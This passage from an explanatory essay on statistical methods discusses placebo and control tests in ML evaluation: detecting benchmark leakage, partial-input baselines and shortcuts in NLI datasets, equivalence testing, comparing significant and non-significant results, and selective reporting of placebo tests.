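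Opoku and Banahene learned much more from a positive control. They deliberately trained four language models on the public wording of 100 questions, with four random seeds each. Accuracy on the leaked wording rose by 25 points compared with questions that had not leaked. It also rose by 19 points on new versions that the models had never seen. The method subtracts the second gain from the first, so it detects only about 6 points and misses an estimated 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). They could not have discovered this problem with the placebo. Truong's injected signal, in the study of training checkpoints, served a similar purpose as a positive control.

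The blind spot affects how to interpret the method's negative results. An audit of five open models on two benchmarks found no advantage that pointed to leaked questions. For four of the ten model-benchmark combinations, the upper end of the interval was about 5 points or less. But if the method detects only 24% of a leak's effect, an advantage of 5 points on the public wording could accompany a total effect of about 21 points. This figure is rough because the 24% is very uncertain, but the audit's negative results do not show that the models are unaffected by leaked questions.

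### Artefacts that need two inputs

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A partial-input baseline is a new model trained and tested on the hypothesis alone. If this model does well, the dataset contains shortcuts. If it does badly, people may conclude that the dataset has none.

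In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed a dataset for which that conclusion is wrong. They added a code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the two words together identified the answer.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Implied | Neither | Contradicted |
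| Premise has C | Contradicted | Implied | Neither |
| Premise has E | Neither | Contradicted | Implied |

Each code word appears equally often with all three answers, so one code word alone gives no information about the answer. But a model that reads both code words can always answer correctly without understanding either sentence.

An ordinary shuffle would also fail to reveal this shortcut. If the researcher pairs each hypothesis with another example's premise, the code words no longer match and the score drops sharply. The gap between the real and placebo scores would then look like evidence that the model reasons about the two sentences.

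Feng and colleagues found a milder version in SNLI, a widely used dataset. A classifier reached 88.28% accuracy with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, which solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. In one example, the word "camera" was enough for the model to label "The young boy is crying" as false, apparently because children in similar training examples were smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the extra noun looks useless to a human reader. That seems too strong for this example, since people do usually smile at cameras.

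A researcher can test for such a shortcut by giving the baseline the suspected combination, as Feng and colleagues did with the noun. A conditional placebo that shuffles premises only among examples with the same last noun would do much the same. Both methods miss combinations that nobody has thought of, and there are too many to list. A new dataset by different writers is a broader test, because their habits are less likely to create the same shortcuts.

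The opposite mistake is to assume that a model ignores the premise because another model can do well without it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI, where their hypothesis-only model was 70% accurate and their full model 91%. They rewrote the premises of 300 examples so that the correct answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. One premise changed from a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding it through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true.

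Srikanth and Rudinger chose examples that simple models had originally answered correctly, so a model that relied on the hypothesis would usually repeat its old answer and be wrong. The full model got about 73% right, while a model that only counted words and short phrases got 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the full model's accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the answer changed from "neither" to "implied", compared with 76% to 90% for the other five kinds of change. The full model clearly used the premise, although it could have scored 70% on the original test without it.

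### Noise and equivalence testing

A placebo effect can also look like zero because the test is too noisy to detect it. Suppose a pipeline inflates the score by 2 points, and the estimated placebo effect has a standard error of 2 points. A standard significance test will detect the inflation only 17% of the time. By the formula from Eggers and colleagues, a pass then multiplies the odds that the pipeline is sound by 0.95/0.83, or about 1.1.

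An artefact must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 5.6 points here, to have an 80% chance of detection. That is almost half of the 12-point gain in the running example. Reducing the standard error usually takes more independent examples, not just more shuffles.

CleanScore's rule for declaring a leak has very low power. It detects a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits, so a model with such an advantage would nearly always pass. The intervals are more useful than the verdicts because they show which advantages the data can exclude.

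Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, argue that researchers should have to show that a placebo effect is small. An ordinary test starts by assuming the effect is zero, so a researcher with poor data can pass it easily. An equivalence test starts by assuming the effect is large enough to matter. If the largest harmless effect is 3 points in either direction, the researcher needs two one-sided tests to be significant at the 5% level, one showing that the effect is below 3 points and the other that it is above −3. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and 3. The table applies both kinds of test to an estimated placebo effect of 1 point.

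| Standard error | p-value for a difference from zero | 90% interval | Negligible by the equivalence test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.62 | −2.3 to 4.3 | No |
| 1 point | 0.32 | −0.6 to 2.6 | Yes |
| 0.25 points | Below 0.001 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes |

With the ordinary test, the noisiest study passes by the widest margin and the most precise one fails. The equivalence test reverses these results. Hartman and Hidalgo give a real example of precise data failing the ordinary test, from a study of relocated polling places in Los Angeles. The study covered so many voters that most differences between the groups were statistically significant, even though its authors considered them too small to matter.

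The equivalence test depends heavily on the choice of limit. A limit of 3 points might be reasonable for a real effect of 12 points but not for one of 4. If there is no sensible way to choose a limit in advance, *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) recommends reporting the smallest limit the data support. In the table, these limits are about 4.3, 2.6 and 1.4 points. Readers can then decide whether an artefact of that size would matter.

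Eggers and colleagues consider equivalence testing reasonable but point out that an imprecise placebo is uninformative whichever test the researcher uses. They also warn that researchers might manipulate their analyses to pass an equivalence test, as they can with an ordinary one.

### "Significant" and "not significant"

Finding a significant real effect and a non-significant placebo effect doesn't show that the two differ, though researchers often report it as if it did. Gelman and Stern (2006) explain why in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. Two identical experiments can give p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which look like strong evidence and no evidence. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that these p-values correspond to estimates 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. The difference between the estimates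 is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

Gelman and Vákár (2019), in *Slamming the sham*, re-examined 38 experiments on whether magnetic fields affect the release of calcium from chick brains. The original researchers had repeated every experiment with the field switched off, as a sham treatment. At a frequency of 30 Hz, the estimates were:

| | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate divided by standard error |
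|---|---|---|---|
| Field on | 0.107 | 0.035 | 3.1 |
| Field off | 0.033 | 0.032 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 0.074 | 0.047 | 1.6 |

The effect is significant with the field on and not with it off, but the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.12. The original researchers compared the differences, but then sorted the frequencies by p-value and treated the resulting pattern as a possible clue to the physics, although much of it could have been noise.

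Subtracting the placebo effect isn't always the best correction either, because it doubles the variance when the two estimates are equally precise. Across all 38 experiments, the sham effects averaged 0.01 and varied no more than expected from their standard errors, so there was almost nothing to correct. At 30 Hz, subtracting this average instead of that experiment's own sham estimate leaves an effect of about 0.097, or roughly 2.7 standard errors.

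Gelman and Vákár propose a model that estimates from the data how much of the sham estimate to subtract from the real one. It treats the real estimate as effect plus bias plus noise, and the sham estimate as the same bias plus separate noise. The model subtracts very little if the sham estimates vary no more than noise would explain, and nearly all of each one if they vary a lot more than that. *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026) discusses Miha Gazvoda's proposal to use this model for placebo tests in general, instead of a pass-or-fail test. With only one experiment, the researcher would need outside information about the likely size of the bias. A commenter objects that someone who uses the placebo to correct the result then needs another placebo to test the correction.

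For shuffled features, the simplest approach is usually to put an interval around the difference between the real score and the placebo score. The researcher can resample the test examples, keeping related records together, and recalculate both scores and their difference each time.

Even a precise placebo result can mislead if researchers publish only the placebo results that support their findings. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang looked for this kind of selective reporting in 377 papers from 11 leading economics journals. If every placebo effect were zero, 2.5% of the tests should be significant in the same direction as the main result. The actual share was 1.29% (95% interval 0.83% to 1.63%), according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Selective reporting of placebo tests in top economics journals* (2023). Some of the studies presumably had real flaws, which should have pushed the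 share above 2.5%, so many failed placebo tests were probably never published. A near-zero placebo is more convincing when the researchers committed to reporting it before they knew the result, as Shoeibi and Yousefi did.
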